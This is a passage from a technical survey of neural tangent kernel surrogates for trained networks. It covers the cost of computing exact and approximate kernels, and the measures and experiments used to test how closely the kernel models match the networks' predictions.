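Here $\varepsilon$ is the size of the pre-trained model's error on the training data. $L$ limits how fast the outputs change with the parameters, and $L'$ limits how fast the gradients change. The bound assumes squared loss and gradient flow, and applies while the parameters stay in the region where these limits hold. A strong enough penalty keeps the parameters there indefinitely.

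As the penalty goes to zero, the right-hand side tends to $4L^2L'\varepsilon^2t^2$. As the penalty grows, it tends to $2L^2\varepsilon t$. A strong penalty therefore makes the bound grow linearly with time instead of quadratically. The bound doesn't fall to zero because the penalty in the proof applies only to the network, not to the linear model. An extreme penalty would hold the network at its pre-trained state while the linear model kept learning.

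Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the difference on RoBERTa-base, which they fine-tuned using AdamW, cross-entropy and LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. On CoLA, where the model judges whether sentences are grammatical, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 10 reduced the output difference from 1.47 to 1.12 and hardly affected accuracy. With $\lambda=50$ the difference was 1.06, but accuracy dropped from about 80 to 75 percent.

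The results on SST-2 were less favourable. With a light penalty of $\lambda=0.1$, the parameters moved a distance of 1.59 instead of 2.52, but the output difference rose from 2.79 to 3.40. With $\lambda=10$, the parameters moved 87 percent less than without a penalty, but the output difference was only 17 percent smaller. The KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, was still 0.43. With natural logarithms, a single prediction has about this divergence if the network gives a class 99 percent and the linear model gives it 62 percent. Small parameter changes therefore don't guarantee a faithful linear model, even in fine-tuning.

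## Measured cost of the kernels and of cheaper versions

Malladi and colleagues tested the eNTK of a language model with at most 64 training examples per class, which keeps the kernel small. With tens of thousands of examples, the kernel becomes too large for most computers, so researchers usually replace it with one that needs fewer computing resources.

### Why the full kernel is expensive

A network with $P$ parameters and $C$ classes has $C$ gradients per input, each containing $P$ numbers. For $N$ inputs, the full eNTK contains the inner product of every pair of these gradients, so it is an $NC\times NC$ matrix. ResNet18, a convolutional network, has 11.2 million parameters, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 10 classes. At 4 bytes a number, they require the following memory:

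| Stored quantity | Count of numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Full eNTK | $2.5\cdot10^{11}$ | 1 TB |
| One value per pair of images | $2.5\cdot10^{9}$ | 10 GB |
| All gradients | $5.6\cdot10^{12}$ | 22 TB |
| All gradients, projected to 10,240 dimensions | $5.1\cdot10^{9}$ | 20 GB |

Filling the full matrix takes $2.8\cdot10^{18}$ multiplications, or half as many if the program uses the matrix's symmetry. The program can work block by block instead of storing all the gradients. But a GPU with 40 GB of memory holds fewer than 900 gradients at once, so the program has to reload or recompute each one hundreds of times.

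Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* that computing the kernel matrix for ResNet50 on ImageNet's 1.3 million images would take at least $4.2\cdot10^{19}$ operations and $1.69\cdot10^{12}$ stored numbers. This estimate counts only one value per pair of images. Because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, the full matrix would have a million times as many entries.

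### Faster exact computation

The standard method computes all the gradients and multiplies them together. This takes time of order $NCF+N^2C^2P$, where $F$ is the time needed to run the network on one input. *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) gives two faster methods that compute the same values.

One method multiplies the $C\times C$ block for inputs $x$ and $x'$ by a vector $v$ without forming the block. A backward pass at $x'$ computes the parameter-space direction $\sum_cv_c\nabla f^c(x')$, and a Jacobian-vector product at $x$ along that direction gives the result. Repeating this for the $C$ unit vectors produces the whole block. The total time is of order $N^2CF$, which is an improvement when there are many classes but few inputs, because the network has to run again for every pair of inputs.

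The other method, structured derivatives, uses the form of the gradients. In a fully connected layer, the gradient with respect to the weight matrix is $\delta h^\top$, where $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the derivative of the network's output with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is therefore

$$\langle\delta h^\top,\delta'h'^\top\rangle=(\delta\cdot\delta')(h\cdot h').$$

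For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the left side takes a million multiplications and the right side about 2,000. For a network with $L$ layers of width $W$, the time falls from order $N^2C^2LW^2+N^2C^3W$ to $NCLW^2+N^2C^2LW+N^2C^3$. Convolutional layers benefit less because they apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so each gradient is a sum of many such products.

In tests on fully connected networks, Novak and colleagues could handle layers up to eight times wider than with the other methods, and so up to 64 times as many parameters. They also computed the full $1000\times1000$ block for pairs of ImageNet images, which often only structured derivatives could do. However, neither method makes the result smaller. One such block takes 4 MB, so the blocks for all pairs of 50,000 images would take 10 million GB.

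### One value per pair

The pseudo-NTK (pNTK) adds up a network's outputs before differentiating, so each input has only one gradient:

$$K_{\mathrm{pNTK}}(x,x')=\frac1C\Big(\nabla_\theta\sum_{c=1}^{C}f^c(x)\Big)\cdot\Big(\nabla_\theta\sum_{c=1}^{C}f^c(x')\Big).$$

The pNTK equals the sum of all entries in the eNTK block, divided by $C$. For a two-class block with 5 and 3 on the diagonal and 1 in both off-diagonal entries, the pNTK is $(5+3+1+1)/2=5$. The approximation replaces the block with 5 times the identity matrix, so it treats the classes as separate and equal. Computing the pNTK takes time of order $NF+N^2P$.

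Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland (2022), in *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, bound the error for a fixed pair of inputs. Writing $\Theta$ for the eNTK block and $n$ for the width of the layers, they prove that

$$\frac{\|K_{\mathrm{pNTK}}\,I_C-\Theta\|_F}{\|\Theta\|_F}=O(n^{-1/2}),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the bound. The theorem holds with high probability for wide, fully connected networks with ReLU-type nonlinearities and He initialization, a standard choice of random starting weights. In such a network, each class has its own independent random weights in the last layer. The entries that compare different classes average out to nearly zero, and the diagonal entries are nearly equal.

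Training removes this independence, so the bound doesn't cover the trained networks that surrogates are meant to explain. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mohamadi and colleagues found that the two kernels grew less similar during training by several measures, including the relative size of the matrices. Yet regression with the two kernels gave increasingly similar predictions, with almost no difference after 50 epochs, which they can't explain. This comparison used 1,000 training images and 500 test images, and it didn't check either kernel's predictions against the network's.

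The pNTK also has a weakness when applied to classifiers. It measures similarity using the sum of the class scores, but the softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. A two-class network whose scores are always opposites, $f^2(x)=-f^1(x)$, has a pNTK of zero for every pair of inputs, whatever it has learned. This isn't a problem at random initialization, because the sum then behaves like any single score.

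The trace NTK (trNTK) avoids this cancellation by comparing the gradients class by class. Engel and colleagues define it as

$$K_{\mathrm{trNTK}}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_c\nabla f^c(x)\cdot\nabla f^c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\|\nabla f^c(x)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c\|\nabla f^c(x')\|^2}}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the block's diagonal entries, which is 8 in the two-class example. The denominator makes every value a cosine, so examples with very large gradients don't dominate. The trNTK's Gram matrix takes as little memory as the pNTK's, but computing it still requires $C$ gradients per input and time of order $NCF+N^2CP$.

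Normalization also discards the length of the gradient vectors. In the toy network $f(x)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$, the tangent features at $x=1$ and $x=3$ are (1, 2) and (3, 6), and their cosine is 1, as it is for every pair of positive inputs. A surrogate with this kernel therefore predicts the same value for all positive inputs, while the network's output grows with $x$. This matters less for a classifier if the direction of the gradients separates the classes, and Engel and colleagues found the normalized kernel more faithful than the unnormalized one.

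### Random projection

Both kernels still compare vectors with millions of entries. Random projection shortens each gradient by multiplying it by a $k\times P$ matrix $R$ of random numbers. The projected kernels use the shortened gradients:

$$K_{\mathrm{proj\text{-}pNTK}}(x,x')=\cos\Big(R\sum_c\nabla f^c(x),\;R\sum_c\nabla f^c(x')\Big),$$

$$K_{\mathrm{proj\text{-}trNTK}}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_cR\nabla f^c(x)\cdot R\nabla f^c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\|R\nabla f^c(x)\|^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c\|R\nabla f^c(x')\|^2}}.$$

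Engel and colleagues set $k=10{,}240$ in all their experiments and drew the entries of $R$ either from a normal distribution or at random from $+1$ and $-1$.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma justifies random projection. *GraSS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) states that a suitably scaled random projection to length $k$ preserves, with high probability, all distances between $n$ vectors to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$ if $k$ is of order $\varepsilon^{-2}\log n$. The required $k$ doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the same $k$ can be used for networks of very different sizes.

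The lemma does not guarantee that small similarities keep their relative size, or even their sign. Suppose two gradients of length 1 have an inner product of 0.01. Their squared distance is 1.98. Even if the projection preserves both lengths exactly, a 1 percent error in the distance changes the inner product by about 0.02, so it could become $-0.01$ or $0.03$. At $k=10{,}240$, the typical error in the inner product of two nearly orthogonal gradients of length 1 is about $1/\sqrt{k}\approx0.01$.

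Calculations that invert a matrix of projected gradients need a separate justification, as Hu and colleagues note for influence functions. Kernel regression has a similar problem because the Gram matrix of the projected pNTK has rank at most 10,240. With 50,000 training examples, this matrix has no inverse, so regression needs a penalty to give unique weights.

Engel and colleagues measured the differences between the trNTK and its projected version for two networks and found that errors became exponentially rarer as their size increased. They know of no proof that errors should follow this pattern. A projected kernel is still a valid kernel, so a surrogate can use it even where it differs from the original.

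A dense projection matrix $R$ for ResNet18 would take up about 460 GB, and multiplying all the gradients by it takes more time than comparing the shortened gradients afterwards. The table gives the time of each kernel and the number of multiplications in the CIFAR-10 example. It excludes the computation needed to run the network and any saving from symmetry.

| Kernel | Time | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
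| eNTK | $NCF+N^2C^2P$ | $2.8\cdot10^{18}$ |
| trNTK | $NCF+N^2CP$ | $2.8\cdot10^{17}$ |
| pNTK | $NF+N^2P$ | $2.8\cdot10^{16}$ |
| Projected trNTK | $NCF+N^2Ck+NCkP$ | $5.8\cdot10^{16}$ |
| Projected pNTK | $NF+N^2k+NkP$ | $5.8\cdot10^{15}$ |

Structured or sparse projections reduce the last term. The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform takes time of order $P\log P+k\log P$ per gradient instead of $kP$. A sparse projection that adds each gradient entry, with a random sign, to just one of the $k$ positions takes time of order $P$. GraSS is faster still because it first discards most entries.

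Hu and colleagues compared these methods on a music-generating model with $k=8{,}192$. Compressing the gradients took 270 seconds with the fast transform, 21 with the sparse projection and 2.7 with GraSS. The faster methods gave less accurate attribution scores, whose rank correlations with the outputs of models retrained on subsets of the data were 0.40, 0.39 and 0.34, respectively.

### Timings on one GPU

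Engel and colleagues timed the kernels on a single A100 GPU. They had fine-tuned BERT-base, a pre-trained language model, on the grammar task CoLA, and trained the small CNN on CIFAR-10 images, some of which they had deliberately altered and mislabelled.

| Network | trNTK | Projected trNTK | Projected pNTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 389 hours | 1.12 hours | 7.4 minutes |
| BERT-base | 1,200 hours | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
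| Small CNN | 50 hours | 9.3 minutes | 1 minute |

Projection made the trNTK about 350 times faster to compute for ResNet18 and about 3,300 times faster for BERT-base. According to the formulas, projection with a dense matrix reduces the number of multiplications only by a factor of 5 for ResNet18. It slightly increases the number for BERT-base, because CoLA's 9,515 training sentences are fewer than the 10,240 projected dimensions. Most of the speedup must therefore come from memory use and software. The projected kernels used optimized code from TRAK, an earlier attribution method. For the unprojected trNTK, Engel and colleagues computed each layer's contribution separately in the two larger networks, an approach they now consider sub-optimal.

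Other timings also suggest that the number of parameters was not the main factor in computing time. The trNTK took 1,371 GPU-hours for ResNet34 and 539 for MobileNetV2, although MobileNetV2 has only about a fifth as many parameters as ResNet18. The calculation for the small CNN wasn't split by layer, so its time might have shown how much a better implementation saves, but the paper gives that time as 50 hours in one place and 8 hours in another. Per parameter, the calculation would be slower than ResNet18's if it took 50 hours and more than three times faster if it took 8.

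The two projected kernels are easier to compare because they share the same software. The projected pNTK was about 9 times faster than the projected trNTK for the two networks with 10 classes, and 1.8 times faster for BERT-base, which has 2 classes. These speedups are close to the factor of $C$ in the formulas. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trNTK when there are few classes, but note that the projected pNTK may be the only practical choice when there are many.

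Mohamadi and colleagues computed the unprojected pNTK for the whole CIFAR-10 dataset, which required about 18 GB at 8 bytes a number, compared with more than 1.8 TB for the eNTK. They note that this still takes a lot of computing resources compared with training the network. Fort and colleagues had found, using only 500 images, that the kernel changes more slowly after the first few epochs. The pNTK let Mohamadi and colleagues revisit that finding with all 50,000 images, and the accuracy of pNTK regression kept changing until epoch 150 in some convolutional networks.

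### Path kernels

An exact path kernel requires saving the parameters from every training step. For ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with 128 images per step, that is about 78,000 sets of parameters, which take up 3.5 TB.

Bell and colleagues' algorithm for their Exact Path Kernel computes, at each training step, the gradients of all the training examples and the gradients of the test input at many points along the step. If the network is trained with mini-batches, dividing a prediction into contributions from the training examples requires only the gradients of the examples in each batch, which total 10 million over the whole run. If each step needs 200 points, as in their test on handwritten digits, the test input adds another 15.6 million gradients for each class. A program with enough storage can reuse the training gradients for other test inputs, but it must compute the test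 input's gradients again for each new input.

Bell and colleagues describe the calculation as tractable for small convolutional networks. Using fewer checkpoints or integration points would reduce the computation, but the result would no longer be exact.

### Gradient methods for larger models

Recent work has made gradient comparisons possible for much larger models, but mostly with gradients of the loss instead of the outputs. A loss gradient combines all the outputs into one vector per example. The trNTK would require about 50,000 gradients for every prediction by a language model like GPT-2, which chooses each token from about 50,000 possibilities. The loss-gradient methods compute influence functions, whose scores don't add up to the model's output and require a label for the test example.

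*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied such a method to a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. Storing the raw gradients would take about a billion GB at 4 bytes per number. LoRIF first projects each layer's gradient to a smaller matrix, then approximates that matrix by a product of two thin ones. For a $100\times100$ matrix, the smallest version stores 200 numbers instead of 10,000.

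In a test with GPT-2, 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, the earlier method LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96 percent of it spent loading gradients from storage. The thin matrices reduced the total to 11 seconds, and a similar approximation of the curvature matrix used by influence functions reduced it to 7. Both approximations introduce errors, but Li and colleagues use some of the saved space for larger projections, which improve the scores. At comparable quality, LoRIF needed 2.3 to 20 times less storage than LoGRA.

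Computing the gradients now often takes the most time. Hu and colleagues processed text with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one H200 GPU. Their compression step handled about 74,000 tokens per second, compared with 27,000 for LoGRA. With the time to compute and save the gradients included, the rates fell to about 8,700 and 7,400. At 8,700 tokens per second, a billion tokens take about 32 hours. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution in language models, reduces memory use by projecting the two factors of each layer's gradient during the backward pass, without storing the originals. It has to use the same random projection for every gradient it compares, including those from different training steps.

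Mahowald and colleagues use output gradients, as a kernel surrogate does, and reduce both the number of inputs and the length of the gradients. They create a small synthetic dataset whose gradients span nearly the same directions as those of the real data, which reduces the number of gradient calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. Combined with projection and further compression, this reduced the kernel's computing time and storage by a factor of up to 100,000 on a medium-sized image task, with similar predictive performance. The method is less useful for data attribution, because a kernel machine fitted to synthetic images assigns its weights to images that were not in the network's training data. Comparing a new input with the real training images still requires at least one gradient for each of them.

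## Tests of agreement between fitted surrogates and networks

Once it is practical to compute a kernel for a whole dataset, we can fit a surrogate with it and compare the surrogate with the network on new inputs. Most early comparisons used only test accuracy. Kernels from trained networks do well on this measure, but two equally accurate models can still give different answers for the same inputs.

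### Matching the network's accuracy

Long compared support vector machines with the networks that supplied their kernels at seven points between 0 and 200 epochs of training. Most of the networks had about 100,000 parameters, and the largest had about a million. The kernels improved mostly within a few epochs, so the support vector machines had lower error rates for much of training, but the networks eventually caught up. Long notes that this fits a theory in which, under certain conditions, a network that trains to convergence becomes equivalent to the widest-margin classifier on its own tangent features. The experiments compare only error rates, so they don't show whether the two functions are the same.

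*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* measures how accuracy changes with the amount of training data. A convolutional network learned to tell dogs from horses in synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. A trained kernel refitted to the same images nearly matched the network's accuracy, but only with a new kernel for each number of images $n$. The network's test error fell roughly in proportion to $n^{-0.307}$, compared with $n^{-0.185}$ for the kernel at initialization and about $n^{-0.10}$ for fixed kernels from networks trained on 16,000 or 64,000 images. At these rates, ten times as much data cuts the network's error by 51 percent and the error of a fixed trained kernel by 21 percent, a difference that a comparison at a single dataset size would miss.

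The same study found that, apart from the first half epoch, the kernel improves steadily on logarithmic axes through most of training, and it disputes the idea that the kernel improves quickly and then slows down. For example, if the error falls from 20 to 10 percent between epochs 1 and 10, then from 10 to 5 percent between epochs 10 and 100, the improvement seems to slow down on an ordinary plot but is steady on logarithmic axes.

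None of these results shows whether a surrogate makes the same predictions as its network. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the two models give the correct class these probabilities:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Surrogate | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Both models are 80 percent accurate, because each gives the correct class less than half the probability on one input. But the network is wrong on input 5 and the surrogate on input 4, so they choose different classes for two of the five inputs.

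### Measures of agreement

The test accuracy differential is the surrogate's accuracy minus the network's. It is zero in this example, and it never reflects which inputs a model gets wrong.

The misclassification coincidence rate, $R_{\text{miss}}$, looks at the mistakes themselves. Engel and colleagues count the inputs that both models misclassify as the same class and divide by the number that at least one of them misclassifies. The rate is $0/2=0$ in the example. It ignores how confident the models are, and a low value can sound worse than it is when mistakes are rare. If the error rates are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the share of all inputs on which the models choose different classes is at most

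$$\frac{1-R_{\text{miss}}}{1+R_{\text{miss}}}\,(e_1+e_2),$$

and exactly this when there are only two classes. With error rates of 5 percent and a coincidence rate of 0.6, the models disagree on at most 2.5 percent of inputs.

The other two measures compare outputs instead of decisions. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the network's and the surrogate's outputs on input $i$, with averages $\bar a$ and $\bar b$. The Pearson correlation is

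$$r=\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

The correlation equals 1 if the two models' outputs, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. In the example it is 0.62, because both models give the first three inputs high probabilities, and each of the last two gets a much lower probability from at least one model.

Kendall's $\tau$ uses only the order of the outputs. It takes every pair of inputs and checks whether both models give the higher output to the same one. With $N_C$ pairs in the same order and $N_D$ in opposite orders,

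$$\tau=\frac{N_C-N_D}{N_C+N_D}.$$

Six of the ten pairs in the example are in the same order, so $\tau=0.2$. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so a $\tau$ of 0.776 means the models order 89 percent of pairs the same way. For 10,000 test images, they order about 5.6 million pairs differently.

Engel and colleagues prefer Kendall's $\tau$ because the Pearson correlation can be high even for unrelated models. In their example, two models each output the true label, 0 or 1, plus a little independent noise. The outputs form two tight clusters, so the Pearson correlation is nearly 1. Kendall's $\tau$ is only 0.5, because half of the pairs contain one input from each class, which both models order correctly, and the models agree on the order of the remaining pairs only by chance. If the second model instead copies the first with some added noise, $\tau$ rises to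 0.75, while the Pearson correlation stays near 1. Yeh and colleagues' almost perfect correlation for representer points has this weakness because most of their probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

Kendall's $\tau$ compares only the order of the outputs, so it gives the same weight to a pair of inputs with probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.9998 as to a pair with 0.9 and 0.2. It can also miss disagreement about the predicted class. If a network gives the correct class probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three inputs and the surrogate gives it 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, $\tau$ is 1, even though in a two-class problem the surrogate would misclassify all three inputs that the network classifies correctly.

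### Results for eight networks and tasks

Engel and colleagues used the trNTK to fit a kernel classifier for each of eight combinations of network and dataset. They fitted each classifier to the labels, not to the network's outputs, and then computed $\tau$ between the probabilities that the classifier and the network assigned to the correct class of each test input.

The smaller tasks each used two classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 or Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The researchers trained 100 networks from different random starts for each of these tasks. They also downloaded three larger image networks trained by another group, and fine-tuned BERT-base four times on CoLA, the grammar task.

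| Network | Task | Networks | Network accuracy (%) | Surrogate's accuracy gap (points) | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, 2 classes | 100 | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 |
| CNN | MNIST, 2 classes | 100 | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 |
| CNN | CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 100 | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 |
| CNN | Fashion-MNIST, 2 classes | 100 | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 |
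| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 |
| BERT-base | CoLA | 4 | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 |

Each surrogate ordered between 85 and 94 percent of pairs the same way as the network. The difference in accuracy between surrogate and network poorly predicted this agreement. The surrogate for the Fashion-MNIST networks had the largest difference but also the highest $\tau$, while the surrogate closest to its network in accuracy had nearly the lowest $\tau$.

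The fully connected networks, which had the closest match in accuracy, misclassified only about 7 of 1,960 test images on average, so nearly all pairs compare two images that the network classified correctly. The $\tau$ of 0.708 therefore mostly measures how well the surrogate reproduces small differences in confidence. This is a demanding test, but it may matter little to someone who wants to know why the network chose a class.

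It is harder to judge how much of the agreement is due to the kernel. Any competent model will be less confident on blurry or unusual images, so two networks with different random starts would agree to some extent, even though neither is a surrogate for the other. Their $\tau$ would be a natural baseline. Engel and colleagues had 100 networks per task and could have computed it, but their results tables don't include it. A $\tau$ of 0.78 is clearly better than chance, but without that baseline we can't tell how it compares with the agreement between two networks.

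### Whether perfect rank agreement gives a copy

Engel and colleagues argue that a $\tau$ of 1 would recover the ideal surrogate, whose probabilities equal the network's. If one set of outputs always rises with the other, some invertible function $\Phi$ turns the surrogate's outputs into the network's. They looked for such functions among straight lines and two kinds of S-shaped curve, such as

$$\Phi(x)=\nu\,\frac{e^{(x-\alpha)/\beta}}{1+e^{(x-\alpha)/\beta}}+\mu.$$

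The researchers chose the constants $\nu$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\mu$ on half of the test set and checked the result on the other half using $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error of the mapped outputs to the squared variation of the network's outputs around their average. Probabilities very close to 1 caused numerical problems, so the researchers left them out of both the fit and the score. The $R^2$ values therefore don't cover the network's most confident predictions.

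Fitting such a map requires the network's outputs, so a surrogate that includes the map no longer agrees with the network without using those outputs. The map also changes what the attributions mean, because the training examples' contributions add up to the surrogate's score before the map is applied. If the map is S-shaped, the same contribution can change the output a lot in the middle of the curve and hardly at all near its ends.

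With more than two classes, two models can give the correct class the same probability and still predict different classes. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and its surrogate gives them 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. If the first class is correct, the models match on the probability that $\tau$ uses, but the network predicts the correct class and the surrogate predicts the third. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that $\tau$ uses only part of the output, so they also report shared errors.

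### Six kernels on the same networks

For ResNet18 and BERT-base, Engel and colleagues repeated the fit with five other kernels. Two are the projected versions of the trNTK and pNTK, and the third is the trNTK without cosine normalization. The fourth, the embedding kernel, compares activations from many layers instead of gradients. The fifth is a CK, to which they also applied cosine normalization.

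| Kernel | ResNet18: $\tau$ | Accuracy gap | $R_{\text{miss}}$ | BERT-base: $\tau$ | Accuracy gap | $R_{\text{miss}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trNTK | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| Unnormalized trNTK | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
| Projected trNTK | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Projected pNTK | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Embedding kernel | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
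| CK | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

(The trNTK's $\tau$ for BERT-base is 0.81 here but 0.78 in the paper's results for the eight tasks. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

On ResNet18, all six surrogates are within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, but their $\tau$ ranges from 0.41 to 0.78. Accuracy does not distinguish the trNTK from the projected pNTK, since both have exactly the same accuracy gap, but the trNTK orders 89 percent of pairs as the network does and the projected pNTK only 70 percent.

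The kernels rank differently on shared errors. The embedding kernel leads on ResNet18, and the CK leads on BERT-base, scoring 0.91 to the trNTK's 0.67. By the formula above, the CK surrogate and BERT-base choose different classes for about 1.6 percent of test sentences, compared with about 6.5 percent for the trNTK surrogate. The CK is therefore better at predicting which class BERT-base will choose, even though its $\tau$ is only 0.52, while the trNTK is better at predicting which sentences the network will be more confident about. Engel and colleagues call the trNTK the most consistent kernel, which is fair for $\tau$ but not for shared errors.

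Normalization and refitting could explain the CK's low $\tau$, which is surprising at first because the network's output is a linear function of the last hidden layer's activations. Normalization discards the length of the activation vector, which can affect the network's confidence, and refitting to the labels can change the weights. Both could reorder the probabilities without moving many sentences across the class boundary. Qadeer and colleagues used an unnormalized CK with a constant, so this result doesn't carry over directly to theirs.

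For the trNTK, normalization improved $\tau$ from 0.66 to 0.78 on ResNet18 and from about 0.5 (standard error 0.1) to 0.81 on BERT-base. Normalization may help by stopping a few training examples with very large gradients from dominating the kernel. The optimizer may also find a good solution more easily when all kernel values lie between −1 and 1. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, so some of the improvement may come from the fitting procedure rather than the kernel.

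Random projection reduced the trNTK's $\tau$ only slightly, by 0.04 on ResNet18 and 0.01 on BERT-base. In *Neural Networks, Kernel Machine Models Spotlighted at International Conference* (2024), a news item from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Engel describes a more efficient approximation that works "without a noticeable drop in performance". That description fits the projected trNTK, but not the projected pNTK on ResNet18.

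### Fitting the same kernels to the network's outputs

As a check on their method, Engel and colleagues also fitted the kernels to the networks' outputs instead of the labels. This mostly reduced the surrogates' agreement with the networks, contrary to what we might expect. The trNTK's $\tau$ fell from 0.78 to 0.44 on ResNet18 and from 0.81 to 0.50 on BERT-base. On ResNet18, the CK's $\tau$ hardly changed, and the projected pNTK's rose from 0.41 to 0.67.

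Engel and colleagues suggest that fitting to the labels works better because the network and the surrogate then solve the same optimization problem. This may be part of the reason, but the BERT-base networks had more than 99 percent accuracy on their training data, so almost all the classes they predicted there matched the labels. Such a large fall therefore probably also depends on details of the fit, such as how the optimizer used the outputs and when it stopped.

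The pNTK result supports the same conclusion. The kernel was identical in both fits, so 0.41 can't be its best possible result. A $\tau$ from these experiments describes both a kernel and the way it was fitted, and small differences between kernels could disappear with another optimizer or penalty.

### A regression network for superconductors

*Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, published in October 2026, tests the eNTK on a regression task. The network predicts the temperature below which a material becomes superconducting, using only the proportions of its chemical elements. The researchers fitted kernel ridge regression to the known temperatures, once with the trained network's kernel and once with its kernel at initialization.

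| Model | Mean absolute error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 2.11 K | 7.20 K |
| Trained kernel | 2.24 K | 7.61 K |
| Untrained kernel | 21.7 K | 31.9 K |

The trained kernel's errors are only about 6 percent larger than the network's, but the study doesn't report how closely the two sets of predictions agree. Based on the root-mean-square errors alone, the typical difference between the predictions could be anywhere from 0.4 K, if the two models make almost the same errors, to 14.8 K, if their errors point in opposite directions. The average temperature in the data is 17.5 K, so the surrogate could be excellent or poor. An $R^2$ between the surrogate's and the network's outputs, Eshbaugh's measure of fidelity, would have narrowed this range.

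The untrained kernel's error of 21.7 K needs cautious interpretation. These temperatures can't be negative, so a model that always predicts 0 K has a mean error equal to the average temperature. If the 17.5 K average applies to the same materials, the untrained kernel did worse than that model. A very strong ridge penalty would have reduced the error by pulling the kernel's predictions towards zero, so the result reflects a poor fit as well as poor features.

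Another October 2026 study, *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems*, found a similar weakness in a physics problem. With the kernel at initialization, the reconstructed curve's peak was much too low and the uncertainty was far too small. With the trained kernel, the uncertainties were slightly too large. The method took the central prediction from the network in that case, so that prediction did not test the kernel.

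The materials study also examined which materials are similar under the trained kernel. The kernel placed CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, although the two compounds share no elements. Both are heavy-fermion materials, in which electrons behave as if they were much heavier than usual, and the training data contained no label for this property. The kernel evidently captured more than similarity of composition, but physically sensible similarities are not evidence that the surrogate's predictions match the network's.

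### Recovering features that the network uses

Lin examined what the kernel has learned in networks whose features are known or easy to label. Lin points out that this is a separate question from output agreement, but it matters for surrogates fitted by ridge regression. The regression splits the training labels into components along the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix and multiplies each by $\kappa/(\kappa+\lambda)$, where $\kappa$ is the eigenvalue and $\lambda$ the penalty. With $\lambda=1$, it keeps 99 percent of a component with eigenvalue 99, but 20 percent of one with eigenvalue 0.25. A surrogate therefore learns most easily from the leading eigenvectors, so it helps if those correspond to features that the network uses.

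In the small modular-addition network, two blocks of leading eigenvectors matched the waves in the known solution. Lin then repeated the test with a one-layer transformer. In the main run, this transformer used waves of only two frequencies, each with a sine and a cosine, so a set of waves had four directions. The top five eigenvectors of a single layer's kernel contained almost all of these directions, with an overlap between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4, compared with at most 0.16 for random directions. These eigenvectors matched the waves of the sum in the output layer and the waves of the two inputs in earlier layers.

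Lin had to study the layers separately because their kernel values differed by orders of magnitude, so the layer with the largest values would have dominated the full eNTK. The same would happen in a surrogate for this transformer, so similarities under the full kernel may mostly reflect one layer, even if every layer's kernel contains the right features.

The third test used Gemma-3-270M, a language model with 270 million parameters. Lin took 1,024 short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, and labelled each by grammatical features of the word the model predicted next, such as whether it was a noun or in the past tense. For each of the model's 18 layers, Lin computed the top 25 eigenvectors of the kernel for one weight matrix. Lin compared these with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the model's activations vary most.

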